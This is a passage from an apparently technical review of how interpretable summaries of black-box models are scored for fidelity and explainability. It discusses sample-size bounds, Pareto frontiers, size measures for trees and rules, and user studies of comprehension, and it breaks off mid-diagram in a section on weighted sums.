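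The exact-match bound assumes that some diagram in the class matches the module exactly. Such a diagram would score 1.00 on every sample, so the frontier would have to include a point with a correctness of 1.00. Torfah and colleagues recommend diagram B to a user who cares about accuracy and not size, and B scores 0.94, which is about 20 disagreements on 333 samples. If B is the most correct diagram in the class, no diagram matches the module exactly, and the assumption is false. Anyone who uses the bound can check this without extra work by looking at the highest correctness score on the frontier.

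Even if the assumption were true, the exact-match argument would not cover most of the frontier, because it applies only to summaries with no disagreements. Diagram C, which scores 0.90, has about 33 disagreements on 333 samples, and diagram A, which scores 0.61, has about 130. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for either score.

Ozaki and colleagues call zero disagreements a strong assumption in practice and derive an intermediate bound for summaries with up to k disagreements on the sample. They still assume that the class contains an exact match. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, their smallest trees need 124 samples for k = 0 and 349 for k = 15, while their largest need 321 and 546.

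Their experiment summarised how language models choose between "he" and "she" in sentences that give a person's birth period, location and occupation. Only 360 such sentences exist, but six of the experiment's 16 settings require more than 360 samples. Querying every sentence would have given the exact fidelity of every tree, with no need for a guarantee.

Allowing some disagreements is still useful for the runway. If a diagram disagrees with the model on 20 of 333 samples, binomial probabilities summed over the class of 16.8 million diagrams show with 95% confidence that its true fidelity is above 0.82. The exact-match bound would give 0.95, but only if the diagram matched the model on every sample.

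Torfah and colleagues had a practical reason to keep the sample small, since every sample enlarges the problem their constraint solver has to solve. But in the runway case, no diagram in the class can distinguish two inputs with the same combination of time, clouds and position, and there are only 72 combinations. A user could therefore merge 13,900 query results into at most 144 weighted cases, one for each combination and output. The method already accepts weighted samples.

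### Fewer frontier points at the tighter tolerance

Torfah and colleagues ran three benchmarks at two tolerances, with δ = 0.05 throughout. Besides the runway monitor, they summarised a neural network that approves or denies bank loans and another that predicts whether a theorem prover will solve a given formula.

| Benchmark | Samples, ε = 0.05 | Frontier points | Samples, ε = 0.03 | Frontier points |
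|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 333 | 7 | 555 | 5 |
| Bank loan | 365 | 7 | 608 | 4 |
| Theorem prover | 338 | 4 | 703 | 3 |

The number of frontier points fell in all three cases. Chance could explain some of the extra points in the smaller samples. Domination doesn't allow for sampling error, so a diagram that matches the model on one more sampled input than a simpler diagram gets its own place on the frontier, even if the two are equally faithful over all inputs. A larger sample removes some of these chance points.

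But a larger sample can also add points, by revealing small, real differences. If the count were equally likely to rise or fall, it would fall in all three cases one time in eight. Torfah and colleagues report one run per setting, so their results don't show how much the count would vary between two samples of 333. The counts also don't show whether the five runway points in the larger sample belong to the same diagrams as five of the original seven.

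The sample counts in the theorem-prover comparison also imply two different class sizes, about 1.1 million diagrams for 338 samples and about 72 million for 703. Either one of the figures is wrong or the class changed between runs, in which case the frontier may have changed too.

So the experiment shows that the list of Pareto-optimal diagrams depends on the sample, not that the trade-off itself is unstable. If every diagram's score is within 0.025 of its true fidelity, as the general bound ensures for ε = 0.05, then the best correctness at every level of explainability is also within 0.025 of its true value, even if different samples put different diagrams on the frontier.

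### Two trees one sample apart

Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, returned to the runway monitor with a faster search method and decision trees in place of diagrams. They dropped the exact-match assumption but had to accept a much looser tolerance, ε = 0.25, with δ = 0.1. They set one parameter to 10 divided by the number of samples, and its value of 0.023 implies about 435 samples.

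According to Joshi and colleagues, the guarantee puts each estimated score within ε of the true one. A tree that scores 0.916 could then have a true fidelity of 0.67, so the guarantee is not much help in comparing trees that all score around 0.9.

Their search found a tree, P, with a correctness of 0.916 and an explainability of 14. A follow-up check found another, Q, with a correctness of 0.918 and the same explainability, so Q dominates P and replaced it. But a difference of 0.002 on 435 samples is 0.87 of a sample, which means that, allowing for rounding, Q matched the module on one more input than P did.

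Q is certainly better on those 435 inputs, but there is almost no evidence either way for inputs in general. With trees fixed in advance, each score would have a margin of error of about 0.026, which is 13 times the gap between the two scores.

Comparing separate margins of error wastes information, because both trees were tested on the same inputs. A paired test (McNemar's test is the standard one) ignores every input on which both trees match the module or both fail. It counts the inputs that only P gets right and those that only Q gets right, and checks whether the split is more lopsided than coin flips would plausibly produce. Here the split might be 1 to 0 or 11 to 10, and neither would be evidence that Q is better. A split of 1 to 0 would mean the trees are almost interchangeable, whereas 11 to 10 would mean they treat about 5% of inputs differently, and a reader might care which inputs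 those are.

Pairing also reduces the number of new queries needed to settle the question. Suppose the true difference is 0.002 and the trees give different outputs on 5% of inputs. The table shows roughly how many queries give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Inputs queried | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Separate samples for P and Q | 300,000 for each tree |
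| One sample for both trees | 98,000 |
| Only inputs on which the trees differ | 4,900 |

The method in the last row works because both trees are readable, so the user can run them on as many random inputs as they like without consulting the model. The user then queries the model only where P and Q disagree. If there are two possible outputs, exactly one tree matches the model on each of those inputs. But few people would want to use 4,900 queries to detect a gap of 0.002. It makes more sense to call P and Q tied on fidelity and choose between them on other grounds.

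The same test applies to the three runway diagrams from Torfah and colleagues, assuming their scores come from the 333 samples. C beats A by about 97 inputs, which is too many to be luck. B beats C by about 13. If C is right on none of the inputs that B gets wrong, the split is 13 to 0, which is very strong evidence for B. If C is right on all of them, the split is 33 to 20, and coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. The published scores don't show which case is closer to the truth, so papers that report a frontier should also report how often neighbouring summaries disagree.

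Scoring a summary on fresh queries removes the advantage it gets from being selected on the original sample, which a paired test on that sample does not. Once the search has finished, only the summaries on the frontier need new scores. If there are seven, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 1,127 new queries are enough to put all seven scores within 0.05 of their true values with 95% confidence. Doing the same for all 850,000 diagrams would take about 3,470. The fresh sample corrects the scores of the summaries on the frontier, but it can't identify a better diagram that the search rejected because of the first sample.

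The user has to repeat the search to find out how much the frontier itself moves. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* did something similar for single trees, extracting ten from the same diabetes-risk model and measuring how alike they were. For a frontier, the user could search on ten new samples, then plot the range of the best correctness at each level of explainability and how often each diagram appears. If new queries are hard to obtain, they can resample the original inputs with replacement (the bootstrap), but this only shows how much the frontier moves and doesn't correct the winners' inflated scores. If a diagram appears in only two of the ten runs, and beats a simpler one by a single input in those runs, the improvement is too small and unreliable to justify its extra nodes.

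## Scoring how easy the summary is to read

Unlike fidelity, an explainability score can usually be computed without querying the model. It is a count of the summary's parts, but it is hard to decide which parts to count. *Interpretability With Accurate Small Models* notes that there is no standard notion of size, even within one family of models. Users who agree to measure a tree by its depth may still disagree on whether it stays readable up to a depth of 5 or of 10. Only experiments with readers can show whether smaller summaries are easier to understand.

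### What to count

Some readers want to understand the whole summary, while others only want to follow the decision on one case. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) calls these global and local interpretability, and scoring them requires different counts.

The usual counts for a whole summary are its decision nodes and leaves. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that each leaf is a rule, so the number of leaves is also the number of rules in the tree. Neither count measures how long the rules are. The total number of conditions in the rules does, but it includes a test near the root once for every path that passes through it. The number of distinct variables is the number of facts the reader needs about a case, but it doesn't measure how many thresholds the summary applies to each.

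A tree's depth is the length of its longest path, and so the most conditions a reader might have to check for a single case, but hardly any inputs may take that path. Average path length weights each path by the share of inputs that follow it, so it depends on the choice of inputs, just as fidelity does. The average number of conditions per rule gives every rule equal weight, however rarely it applies. None of these three measures shows how many paths the tree has.

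One kind of count can fall much more than the other. In *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026), a pruning step cut the average number of leaves from 60.7 to 22.9 but the average path only from 3.32 tests to 3.06. The whole tree is then less than half as long to read, but checking one case takes only about a quarter of a test less on average.

Even the length of a rule can mean either the number of variables it uses or the number of tests. In *Interpretable Outlier Summarization*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) count variables, so a rule that requires x1 to lie between −2 and 2 has a length of one, although a tree needs two tests to express it.

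### A narrow tree against a wide one

Suppose two summaries of a bank's model have the same fidelity. One is a deep, narrow tree, in which each test settles some applicants and passes the rest on:

```
credit score under 500:              deny
otherwise, income at least 8,000:    approve
otherwise, 3 or more dependents:     deny
otherwise, age under 25:             deny
otherwise, income at least 4,000:    approve, and if not, deny
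```

The other is shallow and wide. It tests age, then income, then credit score, with a threshold that depends on the group:

```
under 30, income under 6,000:        approve if credit score is at least 700
under 30, income 6,000 or more:      approve if credit score is at least 600
30 or over, income under 6,000:      approve if credit score is at least 650
30 or over, income 6,000 or more:    approve if credit score is at least 500
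```

| Measure | Narrow tree | Wide tree | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision nodes | 5 | 7 | Narrow |
| Leaves, or rules | 6 | 8 | Narrow |
| Total conditions | 20 | 24 | Narrow |
| Depth | 5 | 3 | Wide |
| Conditions per rule | 3.3 | 3 | Wide |
| Distinct variables | 4 | 3 | Wide |
| Average path, if each early test settles half of those who reach it | 1.9 | 3 | Narrow |
| Average path, if each early test settles a tenth | 4.1 | 3 | Wide |

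Anyone who picks the measure after seeing the trees can make either one score as easier to read. The measure also affects which summaries a search finds. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) selects rules from a large set of trees and penalises either the number of rules, their depth or the number of distinct variables in them. Predictive performance was similar under all three penalties, but the depth penalty gave shallower rules and the variable penalty gave models with fewer variables. Users may therefore be able to choose the way in which a summary is small, with little loss of predictive performance, by choosing the matching penalty.

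### What size leaves out

A tree can have few leaves because its nodes are more complicated, and a leaf count does not include that complexity. *Literati* (2026) builds trees whose nodes can apply a more complicated function to a variable than a single cut-off. On one data set, such a tree needed 25 leaves to match the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 35, and on another it needed 20 instead of 40.

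Paths can also contain conditions that make no difference to the prediction. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) analyses a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read an online article. The person skips long articles. Among short ones, they read any that start a new thread, and follow-ups only if they know the author. The path for a short follow-up by an unknown author has three conditions, but the length is irrelevant, because the person would skip a long one too. Two of the tree's four paths contain such a condition. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) finds the same problem in trees that algorithms had optimised to be small.

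A path through a tree can contain many unnecessary tests. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, examine a published tree for diagnosing heart disease and find a path of 19 tests, at least 10 of which are unnecessary. Depth overstates how much information is needed to justify that diagnosis, but a reader is unlikely to work out which tests to drop without an algorithm.

In an ordered list, a rule's own length can be misleading in a different way. One of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's examples begins like this:

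```
1. if x1 and x3 are on, output 1
2. otherwise, if x2, x4 and x6 are on, output 0
```

For an input with only x2, x4 and x6 on, rule 2 gives a 0. Its three conditions are not a sufficient reason for that output, though they look like one, because switching on x1 and x3 would change the output to 1. Given the rest of the list, a sufficient reason is that x4 and x6 are on and x3 is off. This reason replaces rule 2's condition on x2 with one on x3.

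In an unordered rule set, some inputs may also satisfy no rule. Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, compare six ways of extracting rules from neural networks. On a credit data set, RxREN produced the fewest rules and REFNE the shortest, but they were also the only two methods whose rules failed to cover every input. Deleting the rules for difficult inputs always makes a rule set smaller, so a size score should be reported with the share of inputs the rules cover.

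Overlap is the share of inputs that satisfy more than one rule. It matters mainly when those rules give different outputs. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev warn that measuring overlap only on the rows of a data set can miss conflicts on other inputs.

### Giving some variables more weight

All these counts treat variables alike. The explainability score from the runway example also gives each variable a preference weight, and Joshi and colleagues write that score for a tree as

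```
E = (B − m)(W + 1) + sum of the weights of the variables used
```

B is the node budget, m is the number of decision nodes in the tree and W is the largest weight. A variable that appears at two nodes counts twice.

For the runway monitor, the weights are 1 for clouds, 4 for time and 3 for position, so each unused node is worth 5 points. With B = 5, a two-node tree on clouds and position scores less than a three-node tree with position at the root and time at two nodes below it:

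```
clouds, position:        (5 − 2) × 5 + 1 + 3      = 19
position, time, time:    (5 − 3) × 5 + 3 + 4 + 4  = 21
```

Joshi and colleagues describe the score as putting size first and using the weights to choose among trees of the same size. The formula doesn't do that, as a rearrangement shows. If w is the weight of the variable at a node,

```
E = B(W + 1) − sum over the nodes of (W + 1 − w)
```

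Every tree starts with 25 points and loses 1 for each time node, 2 for each position node and 4 for each clouds node. No weight is larger than W, so adding a node to a tree always lowers its score by at least one point. But a small tree can score lower than a larger one that uses different variables, since one clouds node takes off as many points as four time nodes. The smaller tree would always score higher if an unused node were worth 17 points, because the weights of five nodes can exceed the weights of four by at most 5 × 4 − 4 × 1 = 16.

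A tree with no tests, which gives every input the same output, gets the highest score, 25. Joshi and colleagues exclude such trees from their search.

Each runway weight is seven minus the variable's number of branches, which is six for clouds, three for time and four for position. Torfah and colleagues likewise say that their experiments favoured variables with fewer branches. With these weights, E equals 26 plus the number of decision nodes minus the number of leaves. The three-node tree has eight leaves and the two-node tree has nine, so one could argue that the three-node tree is simpler, but the paper doesn't make that argument.

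In the other 18 benchmarks, Joshi and colleagues give all the variables in a benchmark the same weight. Each node then lowers the score by exactly one point, whether it splits two ways or six, so the score depends only on the number of nodes.

### Who sets the weights, and what a score of 0.9 means

Torfah and colleagues intend the user to set the weights, and they describe explainability measures as approximations of subjective preferences. In the runway examples, the researchers chose the weights themselves, and the weight for position rose from 2 in the conference slides to 3 in the later paper.

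The choice of weights matters more when whoever sets them has an interest in the result. A bank could give age a low weight, which would lower the explainability score of every summary that mentions age. If the bank's model relies on age, a customer who asks for a highly explainable summary would be more likely to get one that leaves age out. Anyone who reports a weighted score should therefore also report the weights.

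Torfah and colleagues also scale their scores to lie between 0 and 1. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so the same summaries remain Pareto-optimal. But they round each scaled weight to two decimal places, which can change the order. For example, weights of 0.012 and 0.014 both become 0.01.

A scaled score is hard to interpret without the node budget. If scaling means dividing by the highest possible score, the two-node tree above gets 19/25 = 0.76 with a budget of five nodes and 44/50 = 0.88 with a budget of ten, though it is no easier to read. An explainability of 0.88 is also not equivalent to a fidelity of 0.88, which matters if someone adds the two.

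### Comparing a tree with a rule set

A user can rewrite the narrow tree for the bank in several forms without changing any of its outputs. As a tree, it has five decision nodes. As an ordered list, it has five conditions and a default. With a separate rule for each leaf, it has 20 conditions. As an unordered set with "deny" as the default, it has six:

```
approve if credit score is at least 500 and income is at least 8,000
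approve if credit score is at least 500, income is at least 4,000,
    age is at least 25 and there are fewer than 3 dependents
```

The shorter rules overlap, but this is harmless because both lead to approval. For example, a 40-year-old with no dependents, a credit score of 600 and an income of 9,000 satisfies both.

A size of 5 for a tree and 20 for a rule set could therefore describe the same function. *Interpreting Random Forests* tries to put different forms on one scale by counting splits in trees, conditions in rules and coefficients in linear models, but these units aren't equivalent. For most of the tree methods, the study required each leaf to contain at least 10% of the training data, which allows about ten leaves and nine splits. It limited two of the rule methods to about nine conditions. But a tree with nine splits has at least 34 conditions when each leaf is written as a separate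 rule. A third rule method, Node Harvest, also had to meet the 10% minimum, but its rules can overlap, so the minimum doesn't limit their number in the same way.

Some of the trees also contain more than splits. SLIM fits a linear model in every leaf, but the count leaves out the coefficients. A SLIM tree with one split and ten coefficients in each of its two leaves has a complexity of 1, while a single linear model with ten coefficients has a complexity of 10. MOB builds ordinary trees, but the study counts their rule conditions instead of their splits. A tree shaped like the bank's wide tree would score 24 if it came from MOB and 7 if it came from most of the other tree methods.

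Kopanja and colleagues convert every tree into rules before counting, which at least gives all the methods the same unit. But writing one rule per leaf can make a tree longer than necessary, as the narrow tree shows, so a fair comparison would also remove redundant conditions from both summaries. Torfah and colleagues decline to compare their tool with others, partly because the tools use different notions of explainability. Researchers who do compare trees with rules can print the summaries next to the scores, since a summary meant to be easy to read should be short enough to include.

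## What studies with people show about size and understanding

In experiments, people generally take longer to answer questions about larger trees and rule sets, which supports using size as a rough measure of effort. But they often make few extra mistakes on the larger ones, and they sometimes find the longer of two rules more convincing.

### How researchers test readers

Most of these experiments give people a tree or a set of rules and ask questions about it. With the bank's narrow tree from the last section, a researcher might describe an applicant aged 40 with a credit score of 550, an income of 5,000 and one dependent, and then ask for one of the following:

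- a prediction: what does the tree output for this applicant? (Approve, after five tests.)
- a check: someone says the tree denies this applicant. Are they right? (No.)
- the effect of a change: would the output be different if the applicant had three dependents? (Yes, the tree would deny the loan.)

The researcher records response times and the share of correct answers, and may also ask how hard the question was or which of two summaries the person prefers.

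People's preferences among models don't always match how well they can apply them. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) calls one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. In one example, users gave a high rating to a rule that predicts a high quality of life in a city if it has hosted the Summer Olympics. They gave a low rating to a rule that requires at least one music recording made there and at least 22 companies or organisations. Both rules are easy to apply, but music recordings don't seem like a reason for a high quality of life.

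### Larger trees take longer to use

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, tested business students who had never used any of these formats. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. With larger models, they answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence, although the link with size was weaker in parts of the study. They did best with decision tables, which list each combination of conditions next to its output.

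In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied only trees. They recruited 69 researchers, university staff and students, of whom 52 answered all 98 questions. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds.

| Task | Correct answers | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
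| Say which values must change to get a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find the unusual property in a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Extra leaves made people slower on all but trivial questions but had little effect on how often they answered correctly. Response time depended most on the depth of the deepest leaf that a question required. In the classification task, a deeper leaf significantly slowed responses in 13 of 18 comparisons. For someone who only wants to follow one decision, the length of that path therefore matters more than the size of the tree.

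The subject may have helped keep mistakes low. Most people know that an animal that produces milk is a mammal, so they could have answered some questions without reading the tree.

Participants also rated how hard 11 whole trees were to understand. The average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes and 0.57 with depth. This is good evidence for counting leaves when the reader has to understand a whole tree, at least a small one. No tree had an average rating as bad as "difficult", and Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending the results to much larger trees. Correlating averages also leaves out how much individual readers differ.

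Some of those differences matter for the runway example, where Torfah and colleagues gave higher weights to variables with fewer branches. Piltaver and colleagues showed people two versions of a nine-leaf tree, a deeper one with two-way splits and a shallower one with three-way splits. About 42% saw little or no difference. The rest clearly preferred one version, but they divided evenly between the two, so a single weight for branching could not have suited them all.

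Presentation affected participants' preferences about as much as size did. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means no difference, they preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92. They preferred a graphical tree to the same tree in plain text by 2.31, though they had used the graphical style throughout the survey, which probably helped it. They preferred meaningful variable names to meaningless ones by 1.54. A tree's node count is the same whether its variable names are clear or cryptic.

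Training also matters. Data-mining experts found the unusual property 89% of the time, compared with 64% for students, so a tree that its builder can read may not be readable for its intended audience.

### New concepts cost more than extra lines

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rules about the food and medicine that suit imaginary aliens, to stop people from relying on what they already knew. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take suspiciously long over an answer.

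The experiments separately varied the length of the rule set, the number of concepts and the number of repeated terms. A concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use. For example, a bank might define "secure" as "income of at least 6,000 and fewer than three dependents" and use that term in its rules, or it might write out both conditions each time.

| Change to the rule set | Extra seconds, food | Extra seconds, medicine |
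|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the input terms | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −7.9 | −13.0 |

At these rates, going from two lines to ten adds 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one concept to five adds about 24 seconds. A count of rules or lines does not capture most of this difference.

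Readers were also faster when each combination was written out in full than when it was defined as a named concept. Each definition adds a line, but the rule sets averaged only three concepts, so at about a second per line the extra lines explain only around 3 seconds of the 8 to 13 second slowdown. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan. Shortening a summary by naming combinations could therefore improve its size score but slow its readers down.

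After a correction for the number of tests, the effect of concepts was statistically significant for both food and medicine, while the effect of length was significant for only one. (The paper's text says food, but the p-values in its table point to medicine.) Repetition had no significant effect for either, and Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should worry less about it. But the estimated added difficulty from one more repetition is about the same as from one more line. The effect of repetition is therefore uncertain and probably small over the range tested, from two appearances to five, but the experiment doesn't show that it is zero.

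None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The instructions told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they could take more time over a harder rule set. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies that asked people to answer quickly or within a time limit. Harder rule sets may therefore lead to more mistakes when readers are in a hurry.

The time people need to use a rule set could depend more on the kind of question they are answering than on the size of the set. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a change would affect the output than to predict an output, which is more time than eight extra lines added.

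Participants' ratings of difficulty mostly followed their response times. Lage and colleagues point out that pay may partly explain this, since online workers who finish sooner earn more per hour.

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) tested complete methods instead of varying one property at a time. The paper proposes rules that allow several values in one condition, such as "state is California or Texas". Seventy undergraduates on a machine-learning course took part, and 66 passed a screening question. Each used five models, one per method, to make predictions for two credit-card customers.

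The multi-value rule sets averaged 10 conditions, and students needed less than half as much time with them as with models from two older methods, which averaged 23 and 35. But size doesn't explain all the results. Students were slower and less accurate with ordered rule lists, which averaged 15 conditions, than with one type of unordered rule set, which averaged 17. Wang suggests that the "else-if" order made the lists harder to follow. The experiment can't confirm this, because the methods differed in several ways at once and each student answered only two questions per model.

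### When people prefer the longer explanation

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) showed students pairs of trees and rule sets and asked which of the two was more understandable. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students favoured larger models on a data set about labour and smaller ones on a data set about contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson thought the students knew more about labour, so that extra steps and variables helped them follow the reasoning. That is plausible, but two data sets can differ in many ways besides familiarity. The students also only compared the models, and did not have to use them. (Later papers disagree on whether there were 50 students or 100.)

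Experts can also object to short rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Kononenko in which doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. The doctors preferred explanations that listed the evidence for and against a diagnosis from every variable.

Fürnkranz and colleagues then tested plausibility directly by showing online workers pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered similar numbers of cases. Two rules learned from their mushroom data show how different such rules can look. The short one classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, and it covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The long one requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and it covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones.

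In the first experiment, 258 people made 1,002 judgements. The table gives the correlation between a rule's length and people's preference for it (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1). A positive figure means people preferred longer rules. The last column comes from a second experiment, whose participants first had to show they understood the word "and".

| Subject | Rule pairs | Correlation | After the check on "and" |
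|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Films | 32 | −0.01 | not reported |

People preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities but showed no clear preference about rule length in the other two subjects. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from only ten pairs of rules. The analysis treats every judgement as independent, even when 25 people judged the same pair, so a few persuasive long rules could account for much of the mushroom result.

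The check on "and" was there because people use the word in two ways in everyday English. If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests don't have to be both. A person who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it makes the rule cover fewer. After the check, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. However, the check also excluded more people. The share who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so those who remained may have been more careful readers in general.

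Fürnkranz and colleagues also connect the preference for long rules with the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "a bank teller and a feminist" to be more likely than "a bank teller". The comparison is only partly right, because an extra condition restricts the cases a rule applies to, and the rule may be right more often for those cases, whereas an extra detail can never make a prediction more likely to come true. Someone who expects a longer rule to be more reliable is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

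In a third experiment, participants also saw how many films met each film rule's conditions and how often the rule's output was right. Their preferences correlated with the share of correct outputs (τ = 0.24) but not with the number of films (τ = −0.08). This is a problem for the earlier advice to print the precision next to each leaf of a summary. Readers may be as impressed by a precision of 0.95 from 20 queries as by the same precision from 2,000, so a margin of error would be more useful than a bare count.

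### A mushroom tree with a single test

A tree can also be so short that it disappoints its readers. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, train neural networks with a penalty that makes them easier for small trees to imitate. They show two trees for the mushroom data. One has an average path length of 1 and tests only whether the mushroom has an odour. The other has an average path length of 6.1.

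Schaaf and colleagues argue that the one-test tree gives too little information to draw meaningful conclusions about the whole model. The longer tree shows which combinations of features lead to each output, and which features matter most. This is their own reading of the trees, which they did not test on users, and they recommend user studies as a next step.

Their argument overlooks that the trees imitate different networks, since changing the strength of the penalty changes the network as well as the tree. In another of their experiments on the same data, trees with an average path length of 1.4 had a fidelity of 1.00 to two decimal places, while trees with an average path length of 14 had 0.98. If the one-test tree is about as faithful, it leaves out very little about its network's outputs. That network sorts mushrooms almost entirely by odour, and a longer tree would make it look more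 sophisticated than it is. For a fixed black-box model, a tree that leaves out too much should normally have a low fidelity, so the correctness score already covers this problem.

A longer summary can still be useful because it can describe a class more fully. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an old distinction between rules that tell a class apart from others and rules that describe it. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to recognise an elephant, but "Elephants are large, heavy and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk" describes elephants much more fully. A search for small and faithful summaries favours the first kind, because once the trunk determines the output, other conditions make the rule longer without making it match the model more often. A bank customer who asks what denied applicants typically look like won't get a good answer from the shortest faithful tree.

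### What a size count can stand for

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from the different things they measure. Huysmans and colleagues, Piltaver and colleagues, Lage and colleagues and Wang had people use a model, and larger models generally took more time. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people which rule they found believable, and shorter rules had no advantage. Allahyari and Lavesson's results are harder to interpret because a student who calls a model "understandable" could mean it is easy to use or that it makes sense.

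The explainability score should measure how much effort a summary takes to understand, rather than how plausible it seems. If a bank's model denies loans for a bizarre reason, a faithful summary should look bizarre too, and one that everyone finds reasonable would hide the fault. A size count measures effort fairly well for small summaries that share a form, a layout and a vocabulary, but much less well when one summary is a tree and the other an ordered list, or when one introduces new concepts.

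Researchers could also base the score on readers' performance. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes experiments that used decision trees to teach people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that need further tests. How well people understood a tree was related to its characteristics. The researchers then trained a model to predict how well people would understand a tree, and used its predictions to help choose one. Such a score would need new data for a different subject or audience, but it would at least estimate understanding.

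Even a perfect score of this kind would only measure how well people understand the summary, but the summary is meant to help them understand the black-box model. Two studies that Lage and colleagues describe come closer to testing that. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) found that people were worse at predicting the outputs of a housing-price model when the explanation was longer or the model was a black box. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) varied how complete and how truthful the explanations of a recommendation system were, and found that completeness was important for an accurate picture of the system. This is a reason not to make a summary too short.

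A simple calculation shows how reading mistakes and fidelity combine. Let f be the summary's fidelity and r the share of inputs on which a reader applies the summary correctly. If there are two possible outputs, and the reader's mistakes are independent of the summary's, then

```
reader matches the black-box model = r × f + (1 − r) × (1 − f)
```

The second term covers inputs on which the reader's mistake cancels out the summary's. In the runway example, diagrams B and C have fidelities of 0.94 and 0.90. Suppose readers apply C, the simpler diagram, correctly 96% of the time (an invented figure).

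| Diagram | Fidelity | Reading accuracy | Match with the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| B, if it is as easy to apply | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| B, if it causes more mistakes | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

B is the better choice as long as readers apply it correctly at least 92% of the time. In the experiments by Piltaver and colleagues and by Lage and colleagues, extra size mainly slowed people down, which suggests that a patient reader would predict the module's outputs better with B. Someone who has to decide within seconds whether to trust the camera might do better with C. An experiment could settle the question by showing people one of the diagrams, giving them new runway conditions, and marking their answers against the module's outputs instead of the diagram's.

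## Combining the two scores or keeping them apart

In the runway example, none of A, B and C dominates another. To choose one summary, a user can combine the two scores in a formula, set a limit on one score, or compare all the summaries on the frontier and use their own judgement.

### A weighted sum of the scores

The commonest formula multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

```
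total = w × correctness + (1 − w) × explainability
```

| Diagram | Scores | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.61, 0.95) | 0.916 | 0.780 | 0.644 |
| B | (0.94, 0.71) | 0.733 | 0.825 | 0.917 |
| C | (0.90, 0.89) | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.899 |

A and C tie when 0.29w = 0.06(1 − w), which gives w ≈ 0.17. B and C tie when 0.04w = 0.18(1 − w), which gives w ≈ 0.82. C scores highest for any weight in between, so a user with only a rough idea of the right weight would still get a clear answer.

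The weight sets how much gain in one score offsets a loss in the other. At w = 0.5, a gain of 0.01 in explainability offsets a loss of 0.01 in correctness. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) describes the weighted sum as fully compensatory, because a good enough result on one score can make up for any loss on the other. This is why A wins at w = 0.1 even though its fidelity is not far above that of a coin flip.

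If both weights are above zero, the summary with the highest weighted total is always Pareto-optimal, according to a theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026). A summary that dominated it, meaning one at least as good on both scores and better on one, would have a higher total.

The formula is still in use. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, state the design goal for a summary as faithfulness plus λ times simplicity, where λ is a weight. They suggest measures such as AUC for the first term and rule count for the second, so λ would have to state how much AUC one rule is worth. (They also minimise the sum, although a higher AUC is better, so anyone using it would have to reverse that sign first.)

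### A diagram that wins at no weight

Now add an invented diagram D with scores (0.70, 0.925), in place of the dominated D from the first section. Nothing dominates this one. A is less correct, and B and C are less explainable. But no value of w makes D the winner, because D lies below the straight line from A to C:

```
explainability
  0.950 |  A
        |       .
  0.931 |           x   (the line from A to C)
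  0.925 |           D
        |                   .
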